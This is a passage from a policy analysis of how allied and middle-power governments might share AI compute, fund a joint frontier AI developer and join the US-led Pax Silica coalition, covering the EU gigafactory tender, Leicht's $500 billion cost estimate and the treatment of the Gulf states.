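Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect allies to contribute in four areas, beginning with electricity. China generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024. Adding Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan and South Korea to the American total closes much of the gap, and adding India puts the democracies well ahead. However, homes and factories already use most of this electricity, and a congested grid like Germany's cannot easily deliver more. China also already has more than enough power for every chip it is likely to produce, so the main benefit of allied electricity would be to relieve shortages in the United States rather than to match China's output.

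Allies also have good sites, such as near Canada's hydroelectric dams, in cool northern Europe and in sunny parts of Australia. A cool climate is worth only $60 million in the model, about as much as opening one month sooner, so the main attraction is quick access to power. Spreading data centres over several countries also limits the damage from any one attack or disaster.

Europe's listed companies are worth around €16 trillion, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. These figures overstate the money available for data centres, because a company cannot spend its market value and the Norwegian fund's savings are already in other investments. Leicht considers the capital markets of middle powers too shallow to finance a frontier developer, so his plan relies on governments. Those markets might still finance data centres, since investors may be willing to fund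 a data centre with paying tenants but not a new AI laboratory.

Political tolerance is the least certain contribution. Phillips-Robins and colleagues hope voters will accept data centres more readily if no country has to host them all. But most of their evidence of opposition comes from America, and Canadians or Finns may be no happier to see their electricity bills rise for the sake of American companies. Some allied governments are at least trying to move faster. The British government hopes its AI Growth Zones will cut up to five years from the wait for a grid connection, and France has already obtained land permits for 12 sites.

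### Hosting compute and owning it

Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster capacity. The data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the global total, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so much of China's infrastructure is hard to see. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Since the two methods give similar results, the American lead is unlikely to be an artefact of the data.

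If the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute also built most of the new data centres in allied countries, compute would be spread more evenly across countries, but control over it would not change much. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and they already build abroad.

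Hosting still brings benefits besides tax revenue. A host country can require the operator to work with local partners and keep sensitive data in the country. It also has more influence over a company that has invested billions of dollars there than over one that serves it from abroad. But a model on a local server soon becomes outdated if the developer stops sending updates.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further and compare hosts to the oil exporters of OPEC. They suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country or bloc leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an oil exporter controls its oil and can sell it to someone else next year. A host that shut down Microsoft's data centre would lose the tax revenue and probably the next investment, and the chips inside would be obsolete within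 a few years. The host would then need new chips, most likely from American suppliers under American export licences. The threat might work once, in an emergency, but a government could not use it regularly.

### The EU's AI gigafactories

The European Union's plan for "AI gigafactories" is the largest recent attempt by allied governments to close the gap. In June 2025, it attracted 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites, according to the European Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that only about ten groups still expected to bid by June 2026.

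The EU's formal tender for AI gigafactories opened on 30 July 2026. It provides for up to seven facilities, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion of the announced €30 billion.

Little of the public money is certain so far. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU has committed €1 billion, and that another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Member states must at least match both amounts. The EU and the member states promise to use the money to buy computing time once a facility is running, rather than paying directly for construction. The EU's share cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. Private partners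 have to raise the rest and find other customers.

The timetable for Europe's AI gigafactories has already slipped. In October, the Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then gave consortia bidding for the four smaller sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The organisers had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the first facilities running within 18 months, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Even on that schedule, the first facilities would open around the middle of 2028, whereas OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, already had an estimated 100,000 advanced chips by December 2025.

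This fits the Carnegie paper's warning, made before the tender opened, that the scheme would probably steer money towards projects much slower than commercial ones. The promise to buy computing time is easier to defend, because extra revenue is worth a great deal in the model. But the model assumes equal revenue everywhere, so it cannot capture a problem suggested by the tender's terms. The tender allows bidders to count large foreign cloud companies among their main customers, and the services those companies run need not meet the facility's sovereignty conditions. Open Future infers that European demand may not be enough at first to make the facilities profitable. If so, the data centres Europe pays for to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies could need those same companies as customers.

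The chips will probably be American too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*.

One of the bids resembles a small version of the network that Phillips-Robins and colleagues have in mind. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia and four other companies plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden into a single facility under European governance. Finland has one of the shorter building times in Europe, and Nokia would supply the network between the sites.

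Europe will need many more such projects just to keep its present share. Its AI data centres will probably reach 2.3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, or around 5 percent of the world's total, according to an early version of Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. The forecast shows that share rising to 8 percent by 2028 and falling back to about 5 percent by 2031, when it would amount to about 21 gigawatts, roughly nine times the 2026 figure.

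## The case for a joint frontier project without the United States

A country that hosts a data centre still depends on whoever supplies its chips and models. Some writers therefore want middle powers to train their own frontier model, which no foreign government could switch off. Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, gives the most detailed plan in *The Moonshot*, written just after Anthropic's leading models were suspended in June 2026. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years and does not expect any government to pay it.

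### Why a state might need its own model

The argument assumes that the best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the US government may withhold those systems from its allies at short notice. If both are true, a state cannot safely rely on American models or weaker ones, so it has to own a frontier model whatever the cost. Leicht says that nobody disputes this logic and that critics, himself included, dispute the assumptions.

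The blueprint that the Paris Peace Forum and partner institutions published in November 2025 reaches a similar conclusion. Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting, and the 28 other contributors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They describe a choice between dependency and weakness: if a state adopts foreign systems, the supplier can copy sensitive data, degrade the service or raise the price, but a state that holds back may fall behind in productivity, science and defence. Public services are a difficult case because citizens can't switch tax offices the way a company can switch AI suppliers.

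Like Amodei's plan, a middle-power project assumes that the frontier is decisive, so the same doubts apply. Its goal is easier than that of Amodei's coalition in one respect, since it only has to match the leaders, not stay ahead of them. But if being a few months behind does little harm, the project is unnecessary.

### Members, and the risk that they leave

Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. The EU has the largest economy and industrial base of the potential members, but no frontier developer and too little compute. Canada has researchers, and both Canada and Australia have good sites for data centres. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could cooperate more loosely. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access at one level below members, without full voting rights.

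He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they can be relied on to join because they need American security guarantees. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help middle powers cooperate, which would be a much smaller commitment than joining a project that Washington opposes.

The United States could weaken the group by winning over a single member. It might offer large data centre investments and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse. He proposes making it expensive to leave. Members would commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no way to take them back, and a government that left early would lose its stake in the company.

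Irrevocable payments would protect the project's money better than its political unity. A Dutch government that had paid its share could still give in to American pressure over ASML's lithography machines, and the project's main defence is the threat to withhold those machines. Such payments also make it harder to recruit members, because finance ministries would have to accept the whole risk before anyone had trained a model.

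### A company with public owners

The project would be a company organised like today's leading AI developers, because Leicht knows of no other structure that has produced a frontier model. About seven well-known researchers and managers would lead it, with offices in several countries. It would buy the best teams and technology from firms such as Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada but not keep their management structures, because none of them has come close to the frontier.

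Governments would stay out of the technical work. Each would appoint a "project czar" of roughly ministerial rank, with a team of specialists, to explain the company's needs to ministers and warn the company before it crossed a political red line. Leicht thinks a great deal depends on these people, because they would have to keep a dozen or more governments committed for years before the project produced much.

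He calls the financial side an "Airbus model", after the European aircraft maker. Treasuries would carry the early risk and own the company, and could later sell part of it to private investors. The comparison is popular in this debate, partly because Airbus did break into a market that American companies dominated. But an airliner sells for decades, which gives a latecomer time to win customers, while Leicht expects a new frontier model to help for only about three months.

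After that, the company would have to keep developing better models while competing with American firms that have far more customers. It would sell first to member governments and high-security users. Members might also have to push their own companies to buy from it, which would hurt those companies if its models were worse. Leicht expects the company to need subsidies for the foreseeable future, in addition to his $500 billion for reaching the frontier, but doesn't estimate their cost.

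### Adding up the $500 billion

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | 275–300 |
| Political support | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Power plants and grid improvements | 10 |
| Electricity | 3 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
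| **Total** | **486–511** |

The chips and data centres account for more than half of the total cost, at nearly $100,000 per chip. Leicht based the number of chips on what one major American developer has already scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than an American company, but he assumes it would need more compute for research. Besides training the final model, researchers need chips for experiments, for further training after the main run, and for the AI agents that write much of their code. The data centres would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, more than twice what all of Europe's AI data centres will probably use at the end of 2026.

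Leicht calls the $80 billion for political support "effectively a package of bribes". The money would pay for cheaper electricity for industry, compensation for regions that host data centres, and perhaps direct payments to people the project harms. He points out that governments spent far more protecting their economies from Covid and high energy prices.

His staffing estimate includes $2.5 billion for the founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other technical staff, and $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they give up by leaving American companies. These add up to $62.5 billion, which he rounds up. He suggests paying senior researchers $5 million to $8 million a year, which would come to $3 billion to $5 billion over four years. That is at most about half of what he budgets for them, but the difference is only 1 percent of the total.

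Other items look too low. A 5-gigawatt data centre network running continuously would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, which at $68 per megawatt-hour would use up the whole $3 billion electricity budget in one year. That budget may be enough if most sites open late in the period, but European electricity can cost two or three times as much as American or Chinese electricity, according to a European Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). The budget for acquisitions is also tight. Investors valued Mistral alone at $14 billion in September 2025, according to *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026).

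Leicht says his chip and data centre numbers "might be off by a lot" and describes the staffing breakdown as speculation. The total is about $125 billion a year, or roughly 5 percent of what public authorities in the EU already spend on goods and services. A large group of rich countries could afford that, but only if they thought the project was worth giving up other things for.

He doubts that they will, writing that "in the real world, none of this will happen" because cautious governments would have to stake their finances on a speculative technology. For now he prefers deals for access to American models, more American investment in allied countries and closer ties between American developers and allied industry. He says some readers will take his essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is absurd.

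### Getting the chips past Washington

The project would depend on American technology from the start. Its chips would come from Nvidia, and Leicht expects Washington to consider blocking the sale, since the project would aim to create capabilities the United States wants to control.

Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped chip sales, members would restrict supplies of lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. The threat is also aimed at Nvidia, which needs those supplies to stay in business and has more influence in Washington than most AI companies. Nvidia would also like more customers, so he hopes it would lobby for the project. Members would ask only for sales to continue, a modest request compared with, for example, demanding a share in American models.

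This might work while American officials considered the project harmless, but they would have more reason to stop it as its models improved. The shield would therefore be under the most strain as the project approached its goal. It would also be weaker without South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and is one of the countries Leicht doubts would join. The main threat would then be to withhold new ASML machines, which would reduce chip production only gradually because factories could keep using those they already have.

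Brookings opposes using these chokepoints to apply pressure because doing so would invite the confrontation it thinks middle powers should avoid. Leicht accepts that the shield uses up leverage that could otherwise help members secure access to American models. A failed project could leave them with no model of their own and little to bargain with.

The company would also need American AI agents to write code until it had its own. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones. He hopes another developer would sell access, perhaps at a high price, or let the project run the agents on its own chips.

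The other way to acquire American know-how is to hire researchers from American developers, since they take methods with them. Leicht calls this a "somewhat legal" form of industrial espionage. He expects it to work less well as developers divide up their secrets internally and AI agents reduce the need to share them.

If the project got all this, Leicht suspects it could deploy a frontier model within about two years. That is optimistic, because most allied countries need at least that long just to build a data centre. Most of the early work would therefore have to run on rented chips and government supercomputers. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one large cluster from xAI, a rival American developer. At that price, Leicht's rental budget would pay for a similar cluster for 20 months.

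### A more hopeful estimate

The blueprint from the Paris Peace Forum and its partners is much more optimistic about costs. It estimates that the most expensive single training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's figure for chips and data centres is more than ten times the cost of that cluster.

The two estimates measure different things. The blueprint extends past growth rates to estimate the cost of one training run and one cluster. It warns that these figures are not annual budgets and that the method has significant limitations. Leicht tries to estimate the cost of everything a developer needs to keep up for four years. His approach is more useful to a government deciding whether to join. The blueprint says that members would probably need to invest much more to keep up as the frontier moved.

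Sharing costs makes the most sense for training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the blueprint's argument, compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so ten countries can split that cost, while each pays for its own use. This is a good reason to build one model together rather than ten separately, but that one model would still be expensive to train.

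The blueprint relies on compute that Europe already has or plans to build, including Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 AI chips, and five EU gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The first gigafactories will now probably open around mid-2028. If Europe builds all seven that it has since put out to tender, they will have a total of at least 700,000 chips by McNeil's figures, or 600,000 by Open Future's. Either number is less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks the project needs, and private investors will want to sell much of that capacity to other customers. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Epoch AI's data, compared with nearly 1.1 million in the United States.

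The blueprint's evidence on talent is also weaker than it first appears. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This includes anyone born in such a country who has spent their career in California. Citations also build up over decades, so the list favours famous scientists over the engineers who train today's largest models. The blueprint proposes to bring many researchers home with good salaries and a commitment to responsible development, which could plausibly work for some. Leicht budgets on the assumption that most recruits will need American-level pay in cash.

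The two proposals also disagree about whether the project would be worthwhile if it fell short of the frontier. The blueprint calls the investment "not all-or-nothing", because members would still gain researchers, data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks that such a project would not be worth pursuing as a defence against being cut off. This is partly a difference in emphasis, since the blueprint also says that only competitive models would end its members' vulnerability.

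### Whether a few months behind is good enough

A cheaper option is a "fast follower", a developer that stays a stable distance behind the frontier by copying and adapting what the leaders have done. Mistral and several Chinese companies have tried this with varying success.

Leicht objects that a fast follower is either inadequate or unnecessary. If the United States keeps decisive models to itself, a weaker model won't protect anyone. If it keeps selling them, countries can import them instead of paying to build their own. He also expects following to get harder, because a follower cannot study or distil models it never sees, and a leader whose private coding agents are better than anything on the market will improve faster than its imitators.

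The blueprint adds that some supposedly open models have restrictive licences. Llama's licence from Meta, for example, prohibits most military uses. The blueprint also predicts that security agencies will oppose the release of open models once those models become dangerous enough.

The latest figures give no clear sign yet that followers are falling further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A year earlier, the blueprint put the lag at three months for some capabilities and more than six for open models generally.

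These comparisons leave out the models Leicht worries about most, those that American companies have built but not released. The gap also varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where being behind is most dangerous because an attacker with a better model can find flaws before the defender does.

Leicht's objection is strongest if access is either fully open or fully closed. In practice a government may cut off a model for a few weeks and then restore it, as happened in June. A hospital or bank that could switch to a model a few months older would suffer little damage from such an interruption. Leicht says that followers have some value, for instance because they weaken American developers' bargaining position and let firms train a model on private data. But anyone can download Kimi and keep it as a backup, so the case for paying for a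 European or Canadian follower rests mainly on uses for which governments do not trust Chinese models.

### Pooling industrial AI instead

Brookings also rejects trying to match the United States. *Middle power AI agency* proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries keep enough of their own capacity at some levels of the AI industry to avoid being at a supplier's mercy, and accept dependence at others. They would share large training runs, compute, testing and selected data, but each country would control its own applications. Members could still buy American technology and use open Chinese models where that was safe.

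The paper recommends concentrating on AI for factories, robots and infrastructure. Europe, Japan and South Korea are strong in manufacturing, and their companies hold operating data that American developers lack. China is a more serious rival here than the United States, since it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings therefore advises against competing on price and suggests targeting sectors such as power grids, hospitals, ports and railways, where buyers care which country's laws the operator must obey.

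Governments would create a market by promising to buy what the project produces. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, and companies could borrow against firm orders, as Airbus did. Brookings contrasts this with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association but little capital and no single body responsible for delivering a product. The main decisions would require a supermajority, so no country could block them alone. Members would keep their access to shared compute and models only if they continued to contribute and kept their own markets open. This would give them a continuing reason to stay, whereas Leicht relies mostly on what they would lose by leaving.

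Although the plan's aims are relatively modest, Brookings thinks it would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. The most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. New joint EU borrowing would face legal challenges, and the EU's budget needs unanimous approval. Procurement could cover part of the gap because governments have already budgeted for it, but trade rules limit how far they can favour their own suppliers.

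Its main advantage over Leicht's project is that it can succeed in part. A better control system for railways is useful even if the shared models never reach the frontier. But the plan would not protect members if frontier models became decisive weapons, so the choice between the two plans depends on how likely that is.

### What governments have agreed so far

The Brookings plan suggests building a first joint project around Japan's Noetra, which is the closest thing to a start on that plan. The venture has 44 investors, including the bank MUFG. Sony, SoftBank, Honda and the national research institute AIST are among those taking part in the research. Noetra aims to have a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robots around 2030. Its cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the project still depends on American export policy.

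Canada has done the most to build partnerships across the Atlantic. When Prime Minister Mark Carney presented a national AI strategy in June, he warned that AI could be "weaponised" against Canadians, according to the South China Morning Post's *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance* (2026). Hogg's *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026) reports that his government promoted its AI alliance with Germany at a conference in September. At the end of October, Canada agreed to join the EU's supercomputer programme as part of a wider partnership, according to McLauchlan's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes the general approach as building capacity at home and forming coalitions issue by issue, which is much looser than the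 binding commitment Leicht has in mind.

Companies have made similar moves. In April, Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced a partnership, and Schwarz Group, a large shareholder in Aleph Alpha, promised $600 million in future financing. In December, eight large European groups pledged to work together on AI projects, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Krempl (2026) reports in *Europe's billion-euro offensive* that nineteen EU countries also plan to direct more than €10 billion to industrial AI. That plan is closer to what Brookings recommends than to a frontier laboratory.

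The closest thing to joint frontier funding is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it will be a non-profit research laboratory combining public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

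That is about one four-hundredth of Leicht's budget. The laboratory will get 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article AI agents wrote from a French news report. If the figure is right, it equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with 3 million in Leicht's plan.

EFAI has too little compute to compete with American developers by doing the same work at the same scale, so it will instead study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. Leicht thinks such research is a reasonable part of a broad portfolio but unlikely to reach the frontier, partly because a developer with far more compute would probably find any better method itself or quickly adopt it.

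## The case for choosing partners by alignment rather than democracy

The Trump administration is already building an AI coalition whose members do not have to be democracies. Through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, it looks for countries that have minerals, energy, capital or factories and are willing to use American technology. Supporters call such countries "aligned", meaning that they side with the United States in diplomacy and trade. This use of the word is unrelated to the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

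In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed the initiative, said he was pleased that Israel and Qatar had both signed a document agreeing "that shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies", according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

### Why supporters put supply before politics

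Democracies do not have everything AI requires. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes what each early member of Pax Silica can contribute. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, India has engineers and Sweden makes 5G equipment. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar have energy and a great deal of state capital, and at least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds. Most of these countries are democracies, but a democratic test would exclude the two Gulf monarchies, which have some of the most money to invest.

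Supporters also see spreading American technology as a strategy in itself. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that the United States should export AI technology, from chips to applications, to any country willing to join its alliance, because countries it turned away would buy from rivals.

They expect these sales to create lasting ties. A ministry that rents American chips trains its engineers on the software that runs them, stores its records with an American cloud company and builds its applications around both. Switching to Huawei later would mean redoing much of that work. These ties are probably strong for chips and cloud services but weaker for models, since a company can often replace one model with another after modest changes and some testing.

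Amodei would reward countries with technology only if they met political standards, whereas the administration mainly requires partners to use the technology. This makes partners much easier to recruit, but it gives Washington little say over how they use AI at home.

### What signatories promise and receive

Governments that sign the Pax Silica Declaration promise very little. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Signatories intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", act together against dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They will also "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text sets no quantity of chips and no deadline, does not define a trusted partner, and has no procedure for settling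 disputes or expelling a member. It does not mention democracy or human rights. Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, describes it as non-binding.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a harsher version, in which the dependencies are "coercive" and signatories seek to build "only" trusted networks, free from control by "countries or entities of concern". The Japanese copy includes spaces for signatures, so it is the better guide to what governments agreed. Neither version names China, but the Japanese copy's milder wording may mean that some governments did not want a text so clearly aimed at China.

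In a second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, hope to widen access to compute, and plan to explore exporting AI technology together. They describe their shared values as entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law. The statement does not require developers to test models or report accidents, which are central to most proposals for shared safety rules. Helberg's explanation, in IANS' *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), was that people should appreciate that "there's no ceiling to technology".

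The benefits announced so far are modest. Signatories get what officials call a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products. At a summit in June, Helberg announced a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, a planned economic security zone in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies, and PaxPass, a system to speed AI-related goods through customs.

It is unclear how much money is behind these offers. In March, the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) notes that this was a statement of intent rather than an appropriation, and found no record of how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. By Leicht's cost estimate, $250 million would pay for about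 2,500 AI chips and their share of a data centre, though the fund is not meant for buying them. The State Department hopes that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add more.

The first large project is a cargo-checking platform in Panama, for which the department has offered up to $50 million. The platform would compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, flag suspicious cargo and let approved shippers through faster. It might also help the United States find smuggled chips. The department invited applications on 12 August and closed them eight days later. The public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times treats this as a discrepancy that needs explaining, not as proof that there was no money. By 17 November, it had been unable to confirm any award.

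### How the membership grew

Published counts of the signatories differ, partly because several countries signed within a few days of each other in June.

| Date | Signatories | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | 7 | Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States |
| Spring 2026 | 11 | India, Qatar, Sweden and the UAE had joined |
| 25 June 2026 | 22 | New members included the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama |
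| 26 June 2026 | 24 | Helberg's count the next day |
| August 2026 | 25 | Count by ITIF, a Washington think tank |

The Atlantic Council gives eleven signatories for December 2025, but Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists seven. The eleven match the countries that had joined by the spring. The Philippines followed in April, according to its embassy's *Philippines Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). In June, Helberg's total rose from 22 to 24 overnight, while the State Department's list showed ten new signatories that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The August figure comes from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), which also counts 35 signatories of the separate AI statement. Some reports in September still gave 24 for the declaration.

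Governments have joined Pax Silica quickly, which shows that they find it easy to join but not that they will do much for it. The most significant addition was probably the Netherlands, the home of ASML. The Dutch government had attended the first summit but declined to sign despite repeated American requests.

The EU's signature shows how differently members can understand the same text. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists more secure chip supplies, better coordination with allies and new business for European companies as reasons for signing. The Commission also expects international cooperation to contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty", the aim of a package of measures it adopted shortly before signing. Washington wants its partners to build on American technology, while the EU wants to depend on it less. The declaration is non-binding, so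 it can accommodate both aims, but a contract for a particular data centre would require a choice between them.

India has had a similar debate about what it joined. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Indian media presented Pax Silica mainly as a semiconductor group and that some commentators called it a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints. The State Department has consistently described it as an AI initiative.

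### A smaller group within the coalition

On 15 November 2026, ten of the members (the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE) signed a second declaration in San Francisco. They agreed on a common way to identify two kinds of asset that need protection, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The first is sensitive technology, including goods, software and know-how that could give a hostile state a military or economic advantage. The second is infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks.

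They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. Bureaucracy Times notes that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out these commitments and how the public could judge the results.

This smaller group includes the two Gulf monarchies but not Germany, the Netherlands or the EU. The State Department called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", so the later members may just not have been invited. But if governments use the working groups to settle how to protect chipmaking technology, the Netherlands will need to take part, because it makes the most advanced lithography machines.

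In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. China makes a similar complaint about coalitions of democracies, so dropping the democratic test has not made the American effort more acceptable to Beijing. Dropping it may still matter to states that are willing to use American chips but dislike being lectured about their political systems.

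### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is supposed to be the main tool for spreading American technology. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign customers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. A country without much expertise could buy a working system instead of assembling one from many suppliers.

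Progress in the first eight months was mostly administrative. The Commerce Department asked industry for comments and published guidance in March 2026. Some companies had recommended letting trusted foreign suppliers join the consortia, but the Atlantic Council found that non-American firms appeared to be ineligible. The guidance also did not mention the National Champions Initiative, which the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had announced in February to bring partner countries' companies into the American system.

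Excluding foreign firms makes the programme less attractive to the countries it is meant to win over. A government that buys an American package usually wants some of the work to go to its own telecoms or cloud companies, so that it gains jobs and skills as well as a service. If it only buys the service, it has less reason to stay when a cheaper product appears.

The programme's contribution is also hard to measure. Nvidia, Microsoft and others were selling abroad long before it existed, and a new foreign data centre full of American chips would advance the policy with or without federal support. The fairest measure would be the number of deals that needed the programme's loans or guarantees to go ahead, not the total value of American AI exports.

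### The Gulf states as a test case

The choice between alignment and democracy has the largest practical consequences in the Gulf. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would use about as much power as Leicht's entire middle-power project. That November, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The United States and the UAE have also set up an AI Acceleration Partnership, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026).

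Phillips-Robins and colleagues have three main worries about relying on the Gulf monarchies. The monarchies have close ties to Beijing, so chips or know-how might reach Chinese companies. Their governments could use the computing power to watch their own populations. And a war could damage the data centres and the services that depend on them.

Supporters answer the first worry by pointing out that refusing to sell would not end the Gulf's relationship with China and might strengthen it, while selling on conditions can weaken it. G42, for example, promised to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The United States can also attach terms to export licences, and a large data centre run by an American company is easier to inspect than a series of small shipments through intermediaries. This is a good argument as long as Washington checks compliance and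 is prepared to stop deliveries, which a government that has staked its AI strategy on Gulf money might hesitate to do.

The reply on surveillance is much weaker. The American conditions are mainly meant to keep technology from China, and nothing in the Pax Silica Declaration limits what a member does to its own citizens. Helberg told the *Financial Times* that the success of Israel and the UAE with American technology was a "strong counterexample" to the charge that the United States serves only its own interests. That may be true, but it does not address the concern about repression. Anyone who supports a coalition because AI could entrench authoritarian rule has reason to object to supplying even a friendly authoritarian government.

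As for war, Helberg has praised the UAE's conduct during what he called "this incredibly trying time". A partner's loyalty in a crisis is valuable, but it does not protect buildings from attack. The practical remedy is to avoid building too much in one region.

The Carnegie model gives a rough estimate of the cost of avoiding the Gulf altogether. In the model, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States, or about $350 million over its lifetime. A one-year delay would cost the owner of an American site $543 million and make the site worth less than one in Finland, Canada or India, so a site in any of those countries is worth at most $543 million less than an American site that opens on time. A developer that chose one of the three over the UAE would therefore give up at most about $900 million, less than a tenth of the site's value.

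This suggests that the Gulf is attractive but not essential for ordinary commercial sites. The case for the Gulf is stronger for sites as large as the Abu Dhabi campus, because few democracies can offer both several gigawatts in one place and a state fund willing to pay for the chips. The model does not cover sites of that size.

### China's organisation and demands for exclusive membership

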